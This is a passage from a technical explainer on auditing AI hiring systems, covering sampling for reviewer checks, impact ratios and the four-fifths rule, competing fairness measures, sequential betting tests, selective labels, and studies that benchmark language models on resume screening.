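| Files reviewed | Sample contains at least one fault | Reviewers find one if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 95% |

Halving the share of faults that reviewers recognise roughly doubles the number of files they need to review. It also weakens the conclusion they can draw from finding no faults. After finding none in 300 files, a reviewer who recognises every fault could say with 95% confidence that the true fault rate is below about 1%, while one who recognises half could only say that it is below about 2%.

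Reviewers also raise false alarms. In a sample of 300 decisions with three faulty ones, a reviewer as accurate as the participants in the first pay-raise study would flag two of the faulty decisions and about 48 sound ones.

Targeted samples can find faults faster than random ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 rejections are faulty, and 40 of those are among 1,000 borderline files. A random sample of 100 borderline files would have a 98% chance of containing at least one fault, compared with 63% for 100 files drawn from all rejections. But sampling only borderline files would miss the other 60 faults. It therefore makes sense to split review time between suspicious files and a random sample of all rejections. The two sets of results should stay separate, because the fault rate among suspicious files is a poor guide to the overall rate.

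Planted test cases can check both the software and the reviewers. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) used pairs of CVs in which one candidate had one, two or three more relevant qualifications, and measured how often language models chose the better candidate. The models did not always do so, and did worse when the CVs were more similar.

An employer could also plant files with known faults among those its reviewers check, and use the results to estimate $r$. If reviewers catch 10 of 20, the best estimate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. Across that interval, the probability of finding a fault in 300 random files ranges from 56% to 89%. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of faults the employer planted.

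## How can totals show that a system treats groups unequally?

Reviewing 300 random rejections would probably not reveal that a system takes 2.7 points off every non-native speaker's score, because no single file would look wrong. A technician can find the deduction by comparing the scores of native and non-native speakers. A system can treat groups equally by one measure and unequally by another, so what the technician finds depends on the measure used.

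### Four measures

The most common measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, set out in US guidelines from 1978 and printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

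The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official status. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, sent a final rule for White House review on 16 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The final rule would withdraw the agency's interpretive guidance, which probably includes the four-fifths rule. Employers could still face disparate impact claims, because liability comes from the Civil Rights Act itself.

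Demographic parity means that all groups have the same selection rate, so that the impact ratio is 1. If $\hat{Y} = 1$ means that an applicant advances and $A$ is the applicant's group, then

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

Conditional demographic parity requires this only among comparable people, such as applicants for the same job or with the same licence. Kaya and Bogers call the set of comparable people $Q$ and calculate both probabilities within it.

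The fourth measure compares false rejection rates, the shares of each group's suitable applicants whom the system screens out. With $Y = 1$ for a suitable applicant, *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the ratio as

$$\frac{P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, A=a)}{P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, A=b)}$$

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Impact ratio | How far is a group's selection rate below the highest one? |
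| Demographic parity | Do all groups advance at the same rate? |
| Conditional demographic parity | Do comparable applicants from different groups advance at the same rate? |
| Ratio of false rejection rates | Does the system lose suitable people from one group more often? |

The last question is the closest to what a rejected applicant would want to know, but it is the hardest to answer. The survey describes a fictional HR company that gets evidence of candidates' suitability only long after the hiring decision. The company uses the impact ratio instead because it needs timely results. The evidence can also be biased. If managers underrate women, some suitable women are counted as unsuitable, and the measure leaves out their rejections.

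Conditional parity has a similar weakness. If women got fewer promotions in their previous jobs, comparing only applicants with equal seniority leaves that disadvantage out.

### Why the measures can disagree

Suppose that 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that the employer somehow knows who is suitable. (The numbers are invented, as in the other examples below that name no source.)

| | Men | Women |
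|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 100 | 30 |
| Suitable applicants who advance | 70 | 21 |
| Unsuitable applicants who advance | 10 | 7 |
| All who advance | 80 | 28 |

The selection rates are 40% for men (80 of 200) and 28% for women (28 of 100), so the impact ratio is 0.7 and the system fails the four-fifths rule. But its error rates are the same for both groups. In each group, it wrongly rejects 30% of suitable applicants (30 of 100 men and 9 of 30 women) and advances 10% of unsuitable ones.

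The employer could equalise the selection rates by lowering the cut-off for women until 40 advance. If 5 of the 12 additional women are suitable, the system would then reject 4 of 30 suitable women (13%) but still 30% of suitable men.

No adjustment can satisfy both measures here unless the system stops distinguishing suitable from unsuitable applicants. If $b$ is the share of a group that is suitable, $t$ the share of suitable applicants who advance and $u$ the share of unsuitable applicants who advance, the selection rate is $bt + (1-b)u$. When $t$ and $u$ are the same for both groups, the gap between the selection rates is

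$$(b_1 - b_2)(t - u) = (0.5 - 0.3)(0.7 - 0.1) = 0.12$$

This can be zero only if the groups are equally suitable or if $t = u$, which would make the system no better than random selection. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) calls the second case rather impractical.

Another measure, the share of advancing applicants who are suitable, conflicts with both. In the original table, 70 of the 80 men who advanced (88%) were suitable, but only 21 of the 28 women (75%) were. An employer might therefore conclude that the system favored women. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites proofs that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict when the groups have different proportions of suitable members. Calibration means that a given score indicates the same chance of being suitable in every group.

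An overseer therefore has to decide which measure matters before looking at the results. Otherwise it is easy to pick the one that makes the system look good.

### The cut-off changes the impact ratio

The impact ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, the 2.7-point deduction has these effects:

| Native speakers who advance | Non-native speakers who advance | Impact ratio |
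|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74.6% | 0.93 |
| 30% | 24.1% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 3.4% | 0.68 |

The scoring fault is the same in each row. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) found something similar in practice. Language models rated candidates from 1 to 5, and with a cut-off of 3, selection rates were nearly equal across gender and race because almost everyone scored at least 3.

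Subtracting one selection rate from the other can instead make a large relative gap look small. In the bottom row, the difference is only 1.6 percentage points, although non-native speakers are about a third less likely to advance. It therefore helps to report both selection rates, not just their ratio or difference.

### Small pools and large pools

With 1,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 30% and 24% gave a $z$ of about 3. With 100 in each group, $z$ is only about 0.96, far below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, an employer needs roughly this many applicants in each group:

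$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 860$$

For a gap half as large (30% against 27%), it needs more than 3,500. Many employers will never have that many applicants for one job.

The four-fifths rule ignores chance. If both groups have a true selection rate of 30%, the ratio of their observed rates still falls below 0.8 in roughly 45% of cases with 50 applicants per group, 30% with 100, and 0.1% with 1,000. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, points out that ignoring sampling error makes the rule usable in enforcement but also easy to trigger in small samples.

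In large pools, the rule can miss a disparity that is almost certainly real. If 30% of one group and 24.6% of another advance, the ratio is 0.82 and the system passes. With 10,000 applicants in each group, $z$ is about 8.6, and 540 fewer people from the second group advance. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an early statistical study, found that the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and wrongly flags a substantial share of fair procedures.

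Significance tests cannot fully replace the ratio of selection rates, because with thousands of applicants even minor differences become significant, as *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) notes. With 10,000 applicants per group, selection rates of 30% and 28.5% differ significantly ($z \approx 2.3$), though their ratio is 0.95.

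A confidence interval for the impact ratio shows the size of the gap and how uncertain it is. For selection rates of 30% and 24%, the 95% interval runs from about 0.51 to 1.27 with 100 applicants per group, and from 0.69 to 0.93 with 1,000. The result from the smaller pool is consistent with either a severe disadvantage or a moderate advantage for the group with the 24% rate, so it would be inaccurate to report it as "passed" or "failed".

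If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the US guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the procedure elsewhere (reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, 2022). The additional data reduces the effect of chance but may combine jobs or periods in which the system behaved differently.

### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

The more often a technician tests for a disparity, the more likely they are to find one by chance. If they test each week's applicants separately at the 5% level, a perfectly fair system has a $1 - 0.95^{52} = 93\%$ chance of triggering at least one false alarm in a year. The chance is lower if they test the running total each week, because each total includes all the earlier applicants, but it is still about 32%.

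*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated the same problem in a trial with pupils. When there was no real effect and the data were checked 100 times as they accumulated, the ordinary test raised a false alarm in 37.6% of runs, compared with about 2% for tests designed for continuous monitoring. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) checked simulated survey data after every ten respondents. Ordinary tests again raised far too many false alarms, while the rate for tests designed for continuous monitoring stayed below 5%.

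Website developers had this problem when they watched dashboards comparing two versions of a page. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) proposed replacing the dashboards' p-values with ones that stay valid whenever the user decides to stop. Tests that use these p-values usually have somewhat less power than a single test at a fixed sample size. An employer that can commit to a fixed schedule, such as four checks a year, can use a group-sequential test, which sets stricter thresholds to account for the planned number of checks.

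### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a sequential test in which an overseer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on which group will do better. If the system is fair, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large profit is evidence of a disparity.

In each round, the overseer compares the next native speaker with the next non-native speaker. Let $g_t$ be 1 if only the native speaker advances, −1 if only the non-native speaker does, and 0 if both or neither do. The overseer's money after round $t$ is

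$$K_t = K_{t-1}(1 + \lambda_t g_t)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the share of the money at stake. A positive $\lambda_t$ is a bet on native speakers and a negative one a bet on non-native speakers. The full procedure is:

1. Set $K_0 = 1$ and $\lambda_1 = 0$, and choose the acceptable chance of a false alarm, $\alpha$.
2. Record $g_t$ for the next pair and calculate $K_t$.
3. Raise an alarm if $K_t \geq 1/\alpha$. For $\alpha = 5\%$, this means 20 units.
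4. Otherwise, set the next bet from the results so far and return to step 2.

For step 4, Chugg and colleagues use a rule called Online Newton Step. In a form that fits the equation above, it is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \frac{2}{2 - \ln 3} \cdot \frac{z_t}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} z_i^2}, \qquad z_i = \frac{g_i}{1 + \lambda_i g_i}$$

with any result above ½ or below −½ cut back to that limit. The bet moves towards the group that has been doing better, by smaller steps as evidence accumulates.

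For example, with a constant bet of 0.2, the money grows from 1 to 1.2 if only the native speaker advances in the first round. If both advance in the second, it stays at 1.2. If only the non-native speaker advances in the third, it falls to $1.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. When both groups have the same selection rate, the average value of $g_t$ is zero, so the expected amount of money stays at 1 unit. If the money had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, an overseer who stopped at that point would have more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm therefore stays at or below 5%, even if the overseer checks after every pair for years.

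If the true rates are 30% and 24%, the best constant bet is about 0.15, and the money would reach 20 after roughly 660 pairs on average. An overseer doesn't know the best bet in advance, so the adaptive rule will usually need more pairs. The waiting time grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap half as large takes at least four times as long to detect.

Almost no two groups have exactly equal selection rates, so a test of exact equality will eventually raise an alarm about a trivial gap. To tolerate a gap of up to $\varepsilon$, the overseer can split the money between two games, one for each direction of the gap, and subtract $\varepsilon$ from the difference in each. The overseer can also test the four-fifths rule by betting a positive share of the money on $0.8Y_0 - Y_1$, where $Y_0$ is 1 if the applicant from the higher-rate group advances and 0 otherwise, and $Y_1$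 is the same for the lower-rate group. This bet makes money on average only if the lower group's true selection rate is less than 0.8 times the higher group's.

Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without correction was sometimes faster, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. The ordinary test was slower than the betting test once corrected for repetition. When they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, the betting test still detected the change and kept false alarms within the limit. It may miss a brief disparity, such as one caused by a faulty update that someone reverses after a week.

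### Jobs and stages that cancel out

Totals across several jobs can hide large disparities within them:

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Office job | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 400 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 1.00 |

Combining jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose 10 of 100 men (10%) and 48 of 400 women (12%) advance for one job, and 200 of 400 men (50%) and 55 of 100 women (55%) advance for another. Women do better in both jobs, but overall 42% of men and only 21% of women advance, because most women applied for the job that was harder to get. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing applicants within each job, as conditional demographic parity requires, avoids it.

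Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found hidden disparities of the first kind in real data in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened between 2018 and 2022 by models from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a model for each position either recommended them or did not.

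Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants' applications and 52.5% of Black applicants', a ratio of 0.90. The other groups' ratios also exceeded 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data had both a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap for Black applicants. These positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 15%. Even grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of these disparities.

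Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms by chance, so these figures include the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one (at place $k$) that is no larger than $0.05k/m$, and counts the first $k$ as significant. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants.

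The data don't measure suitability, so they can't show how much of the gap reflects job-relevant differences. They do show that an overall pass is weak evidence, since an employer using one of the flagged models would learn little from the vendor's average. Yet the official example calculation for New York City's bias-audit law appears to combine data across employers and positions.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* describes an earlier audit of seven pymetrics models. The audit concluded that the modelling process met a legal standard, but it did not publish bias statistics for the finished models. Brookings recommends publishing specific figures and sampling models from different job categories.

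Disparities at different stages of hiring can also offset each other. If 80% of men and 60% of women pass a CV screen, and then 30% of those men and 40% of those women pass an interview, 24% of each group get through. The final impact ratio is 1, but the ratio at the screen is 0.75. The higher pass rate for women at the interview does not help the women rejected at the screen. Small gaps can accumulate too. If three stages each have a ratio of 0.9, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the combined ratio is $0.9^3 = 0.73$, which fails it.

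### Combinations of race and sex

A system can look fair when race and sex are checked separately and still disadvantage particular combinations of the two. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and 40 White men, 20 White women, 20 Black men and 40 Black women advance. The selection rate is 30% for men, women, White applicants and Black applicants, but White women and Black men advance half as often as the other two groups.

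Checking combinations of race and gender can also reveal unexpected gaps. *AgentFairBench* compared decisions on matched fictional profiles with different names. The impact ratio fell below 0.8 in one of 34 comparisons, where a model selected 50.0% of profiles with names typical of White men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women. The benchmark used only 24 profiles, and the paper presents the ratio as a screening statistic, not a finding about a deployed system.

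Dividing applicants into more, smaller groups makes a large gap between the highest and lowest selection rates more likely to arise by chance. If eight groups of 100 applicants all have a true selection rate of 30%, the lowest observed rate will typically be around 23% and the highest around 37%. The ratio of lowest to highest is then about 0.64, well below the four-fifths threshold, by chance alone. Each group would need about 380 applicants for the typical ratio to reach 0.8.

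### Effects in the tails

Two groups can have the same average score but be selected at different rates. If both average 60 but one has a standard deviation of 15 and the other 13.5, a cut-off that admits 5% of the first group admits only 3.4% of the second. Comparing selection rates at the actual cut-off, rather than average scores, would reveal this difference if the groups were large enough.

*Bias in the Tails* describes a different effect, which even selection rates can miss. The researchers had four language models write nearly a million four-sentence summaries of fictional CVs. Each CV had eight versions with different names, one for each combination of race and sex. In each summary, three sentences covered the applicant's experience, and the fourth assessed how well the applicant suited the job. The "tails" in the title are the largest differences between versions of the same CV,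 not unusually high or low scores.

Changing the candidate's name made little difference to the factual sentences. It usually made little difference to the final sentence too, but occasionally that sentence changed a lot. In one case, it described a candidate for chief executive as having "the ability to direct staff" under one name and a record of "staff management" under another.

Two language models then scored the applicants' fit from 1 to 10 based on the CV, only the final sentence of a summary, or the whole summary. The table shows how often scores within a set differed by at least 2 points, and how often two versions fell on opposite sides of a cut-off of 6.

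| What the model saw | GPT-4o-mini: gap of 2+ | GPT-4o-mini: opposite decisions | Gemma: gap of 2+ | Gemma: opposite decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV | 5.4% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Final sentence only | 14.0% | 8.8% | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When the models scored the CVs directly, some groups consistently got higher scores than others. When they were given only the final sentence, this pattern nearly disappeared, so a comparison of group averages would have shown an improvement. But individual scores had become less stable. A name might raise one applicant's score by 2 points and lower another's by 2, and the two changes would cancel out in the average.

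In 72% to 88% of the cases where a different name greatly changed the summary's final sentence, running the same name again also changed it greatly. Most of these summaries were already unstable, and changing the name made them more so. An employer could therefore run each application twice and send those with large differences to a reviewer, which would catch many of the unstable cases without the employer knowing anyone's race or sex.

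Scores based on the whole summary were about as stable as those based on the CV, so the practical risk is smaller when the next reader sees more than the final sentence. The exception was the tenth of sets in which the final sentence varied most in how much initiative it attributed to the applicant. Among these, scores differed by at least 2 points in 15.2% of sets when based on the whole summary, compared with 7.2% when based on the CV. The scorers were language models, so the results don't show how human recruiters would react.

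One employer's totals also can't show whether the same people are being rejected everywhere they apply, because those totals cover only that employer's decisions. Bommasani and colleagues found that among pymetrics applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

### Missing and inferred group data

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each one. About 60% of the pymetrics data lacked information on race and 52% lacked it on gender, partly because employers decided whether the vendor could ask. Bommasani and colleagues used only the race that applicants had stated. They expect this to underestimate the number of people affected, because it left out many applicants, as well as positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

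People who answer may also differ from those who don't. If Black applicants who expect discrimination leave the question blank, and their experience or type of job also affects their scores, the ratio among those who answered could be too high or too low. Collecting more data of the same kind would not correct this.

US employers may soon collect less of this information. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which larger employers give the race and sex of their staff. A separate plan would end the requirement to keep data on selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. According to the National Law Review, the two changes together could remove the main federal requirement to collect applicants' demographic data, though some state and local requirements would remain.

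Overseers can also infer group membership from names. Kaya and Bogers did this at Jobindex with high accuracy, but they only had to distinguish men from women in Denmark. Names often indicate race less reliably, and first names can be ambiguous in countries with more varied naming customs.

Random labelling errors make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose two equally large groups have selection rates of 30% and 24%, and the method mislabels 15% of each. The measured rates are then

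$$0.85 \times 30\% + 0.15 \times 24\% = 29.1\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.85 \times 24\% + 0.15 \times 30\% = 24.9\%$$

The gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.2, and the impact ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.86. Detecting the smaller gap takes about twice as many applicants.

Even a low error rate can distort the results for a small minority. If 900 majority and 100 minority applicants apply and the method mislabels 5% of each group, it labels 140 people as minority applicants, about a third of whom (45) belong to the majority. If the minority's true selection rate were 0.80 times the majority's, the measured ratio would be about 0.87.

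Errors in labels inferred from names can also exaggerate a disparity if the hiring system reacts to names. A system that penalises distinctively Turkish names would harm the Turkish applicants who are easiest to identify by name, but not those whose names sound German. The measured gap would be larger than the gap for Turkish applicants as a whole. To estimate how often the labels are wrong and whether the errors are related to the system's decisions, an employer could ask a sample of applicants to state their group voluntarily and store the answers where recruiters can't see them.

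## How can totals show whether a system picks suitable people?

A lottery would pass most tests for unequal treatment because it selects applicants from every group at the same rate and rejects the same share of suitable applicants from each. But it does not help an employer find suitable applicants, so employers need a separate measure of how well a system selects.

### Neutral scores from a system that cannot judge CVs

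In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested 13 versions of eight public AI platforms. He wrote one fictitious CV for each of three jobs (finance director, HR manager and head of fraud) and asked the models to rate each one from 1 to 100. For two of the CVs, Grok 3 gave the same average score to every combination of race and gender suggested by the names.

Webster then submitted the CVs for the wrong jobs. For the HR job, Grok gave the HR CV 92, the fraud CV 92 and the finance CV 89. Across all three jobs, whether a CV matched the job explained none of the variation in Grok's scores. It explained 79% of the variation for the best model, GPT-4o, which gave the same three CVs 83, 61 and 24 for the HR job.

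Grok's scores were not random, though. It gave a CV describing restaurant-style service work 15 for the finance job, but gave 92 to a similar CV that Webster had filled with nonsensical uses of finance terms, such as a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. One version of Mistral's LeChat gave the two CVs 10 and 89.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both low scores. The study used few CVs and tested only free public versions of the models from 2025, so it can't show how common the problem is in commercial hiring systems.

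### Why false rejections leave no record

An employer finds out how well people do a job only if it hires them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In the notation of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the recorded outcome is

$$Y = ZY^*$$

where $Y^*$ is how an applicant would turn out (1 for good, 0 for bad) and $Z$ is 1 if the employer selects them and 0 if it does not. A zero in the records can therefore mean a bad hire or someone nobody hired. Zhao and Wei insist on treating the second kind as missing. According to Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, a common way to train screening software is to count everyone the employer did not interview as unsuitable, which teaches the software that past rejections were right.

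Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and that the employer hires everyone who scores at least 80. (The numbers are invented.)

| Score | Applicants | Suitable | Share suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 40 | 25 | 63% |
| 80–89 | 60 | 35 | 58% |
| 60–79 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 40–59 | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| 0–39 | 400 | 40 | 10% |

The employer sees outcomes only for the top two rows, where 60 of the 100 hires turn out well. It doesn't know that it rejected 230 suitable people, and its records would look the same if it had rejected only 30.

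The top two rows alone also make the score look almost useless, because 63% and 58% are too close to tell apart with 100 hires. Across all applicants, however, the share of suitable people rises with the score, from 10% to 63%. The employer hired only people with high scores, so there are no low-scoring hires to compare them with, a problem called restriction of range.

If scores and performance follow bell curves and have a linear relationship, the correlation among hires is

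$$r_h = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation among all applicants and $u$ is the standard deviation of hires' scores divided by that of all applicants' scores. When an employer hires the top 10%, $u$ is about 0.41, so a correlation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.23.

An employer has everyone's scores, so it can reverse the formula to estimate $r$. But with 50 hires, the 95% confidence interval for $r$ would run from about −0.1 to 0.8. The correction also assumes that the employer chose people by score alone. If recruiters also relied on something they did not record, such as a phone call, the data may only narrow $r$ to a range.

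Missing outcomes can also distort comparisons between groups. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a hiring manager who holds African American applicants to a higher standard. Those hired are unusually good, so software trained on their performance will overestimate the group. Strong results among a group's hires can therefore mean that the employer was too strict with the group's other applicants.

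### Advancing people to learn about them

The most direct remedy is to advance a few randomly chosen applicants whom the system would have rejected. In the example, 230 of the 900 rejected applicants (26%) are suitable. If the employer tried out 50 of the 900 and 13 did well, it could estimate that it had rejected between about 140 and 360 suitable people. Sampling from every score band would also undo the restriction of range.

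The drawback is that 37 of the 50 would be unsuitable. Only interviewing the 50 is cheaper, but the employer then learns how they perform in an interview rather than on the job.

Li and colleagues studied a more selective way to learn. They used 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. Recruiters there rejected 95% of applicants on the basis of their CVs, and only about 10% of those they interviewed ended up in a job. Li and colleagues built one model that chose the people most likely to be hired if interviewed, and another that added a bonus for uncertainty:

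$$\text{score} = \hat{E}[Y \mid X] + 1.96 \times B(X)$$

The first term is the predicted chance of being hired, given the applicant's details $X$. The bonus $B(X)$ is larger for people with unusual combinations of details, because the model has little data about them. For example, an applicant with a prediction of 12% and a bonus of 5 points scores 21.8, while one with a prediction of 15% and a bonus of 2 points scores 18.9. After each round of 100 applicants, the model learns from the results and the bonuses for similar people shrink.

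| Who chooses the interviewees | Share hired after interview | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model without bonus | 32% (estimated) | 4.2% |
| Model with bonus | 27% (estimated) | 24.3% |

Li and colleagues also had to deal with selective labels, because the models chose many people whom the company never interviewed. They inferred how those people would have done from the results of interviewed applicants with similar CVs. If only one in ten such applicants got an interview, that one counted ten times. This method works only if recruiters did not use information missing from the data to pick the better candidates.

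The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others, which made it possible to test whether recruiters were good at spotting weak applicants. If they were, the people whom strict recruiters advanced should have been hired after interview more often than those whom lenient recruiters advanced, but they weren't. A company that replaces its recruiters with one program and one cut-off can't run this test unless it varies the cut-off on purpose.

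The study was not a live trial, and it counted applicants as "hired" if the company's own interviewers approved them and they accepted an offer. It had little evidence on job performance, because only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had a performance rating.

### Asking experts to rate rejected files

Expert ratings of rejected files are faster and cheaper than trial hires. Zhao and Wei recommend using a written scoring guide, assigning several raters to each file, and keeping a record of their disagreements even after they settle on a rating. Matching one recruiter's opinion doesn't show that software is as good as people, since another recruiter might have disagreed.

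Experts may agree more on the order of candidates than on their scores. Three recruiters with an average of 18 years' experience rated Webster's three CVs, and all put them in the same order, although their scores differed. But he had designed the CVs to differ clearly in quality.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combined experts' decisions with observed outcomes in simulations where, as in hiring, outcomes were known only for the cases that people had selected. The combined method performed better than the other methods in all but one of the simulated situations. But experts in hiring may share a wrong idea of a good candidate. At the company Li and colleagues studied, the interviewees who best fit the pattern of recruiters' past choices were no more likely to be hired than the rest.

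### Test CVs with a known better candidate

Test CVs avoid the problem of missing outcomes because the tester decides in advance who is better. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* used 186 real job adverts. For each, a language model wrote a CV that met all the requirements, then made a worse version by removing one to three required qualifications, or a better one by adding one to three preferred ones. Nine models then compared pairs of CVs and could choose either candidate or neither.

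The table gives results for six of them. The ranges cover CVs written by two different models, Claude and Gemini.

| Model | Better candidate chosen, one qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% |
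| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

Most models erred mainly by refusing to choose. For the median model, 93% of errors were refusals and 7% were choices of the worse candidate. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, as 65% of its errors were wrong choices. A hiring system could send both files to a person after a refusal, but a wrong choice could reject the better candidate without anyone noticing.

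When two candidates were equally qualified, the right answer was to choose neither. In the software engineering tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 99% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. The models' explanations sometimes cited better formatting when the two CVs were formatted similarly.

Accuracy was on average 9 percentage points lower on anonymised real CVs from an online forum, so results on artificial CVs probably overstate accuracy on real ones. The comparisons are also easier than many real ones, because the better candidate has everything the other has and more. Recruiters often have to choose between a candidate with more experience and one with a better degree. Even a perfect result would show only that a model can compare a CV with an advert, not that the advert lists what the job requires.

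Larger and newer models generally did better, and later releases have already overtaken those in the table. Employers can run the same test on a current model with their own adverts, which also reduces the risk that the test CVs were in the model's training data.

### Measuring offers, starts and retention

The field experiment on AI-led interviews described at the start shows how to follow applicants through to employment. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, and applicants then took a standardised language and reasoning test. Human recruiters still made all the evaluations and hiring decisions.

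| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer (13,557) | AI interviewer (40,103) |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Each percentage is a share of everyone assigned to that kind of interview, including those who dropped out or were rejected. This makes the comparison fair even though nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. Comparing only the people hired could be misleading, because recruiters may hire different kinds of people depending on the interview method.

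Job offers alone would have been weak evidence that AI-led interviews helped pick suitable people. Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had led and gave those applicants higher interview scores, so they might have been more generous to them. If so, a larger share of the applicants offered jobs after an AI-led interview should have failed to start or stay. But 56% of them were still employed a month later, compared with 53% of those offered jobs after a human-led interview.

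The retention gain came from more people starting the job. Chicago Booth's summary of the study, *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, says that people who accepted an offer and started were 6% more likely to stay if the AI had interviewed them, but in the paper this figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started. Among those who started, about 82% in both groups were still there after a month.

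Staying employed for a month is also a limited test of suitability. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that hired workers' productivity did not decline, but Zhao and Wei point out that productivity records cover only some of the hires. After the experiment, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm.

An employer could test scoring software in the same way, by randomly assigning applicants to the old or the new screening method. But the employer would need about 11,700 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in the last row of the table.

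### Drift, and what to watch before outcomes arrive

Evidence that a system selects well can go out of date because of drift, a change over time in applicants, jobs or software that alters how well the system works. An employer that relies on outcomes will detect drift late, since the first performance ratings may take a year, but some other measurements are available immediately.

**Score distributions.** Suppose 30% of 1,000 applicants scored above the cut-off last month and 24% of 1,000 did this month. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance ($z \approx 3$), but the applicants, their files or the software could have changed. A technician can narrow this down by having the system rescore a fixed set of old applications. If their scores have also fallen, the software has changed. If not, the cause is probably in the new applications.

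The **input mix** includes where applicants come from, what languages they speak, which file formats they use and how good their recordings are. Seemingly trivial changes in these inputs can alter a system's output. Zhao and Wei describe an audit by Rhea and colleagues in which two commercial personality-prediction systems gave materially different results when the same person's information came in another file format or from another source.

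If recruiters suddenly start overriding more of the system's scores, they may have noticed a fault. A falling override rate is harder to interpret, because the system may have improved or recruiters may have stopped checking.

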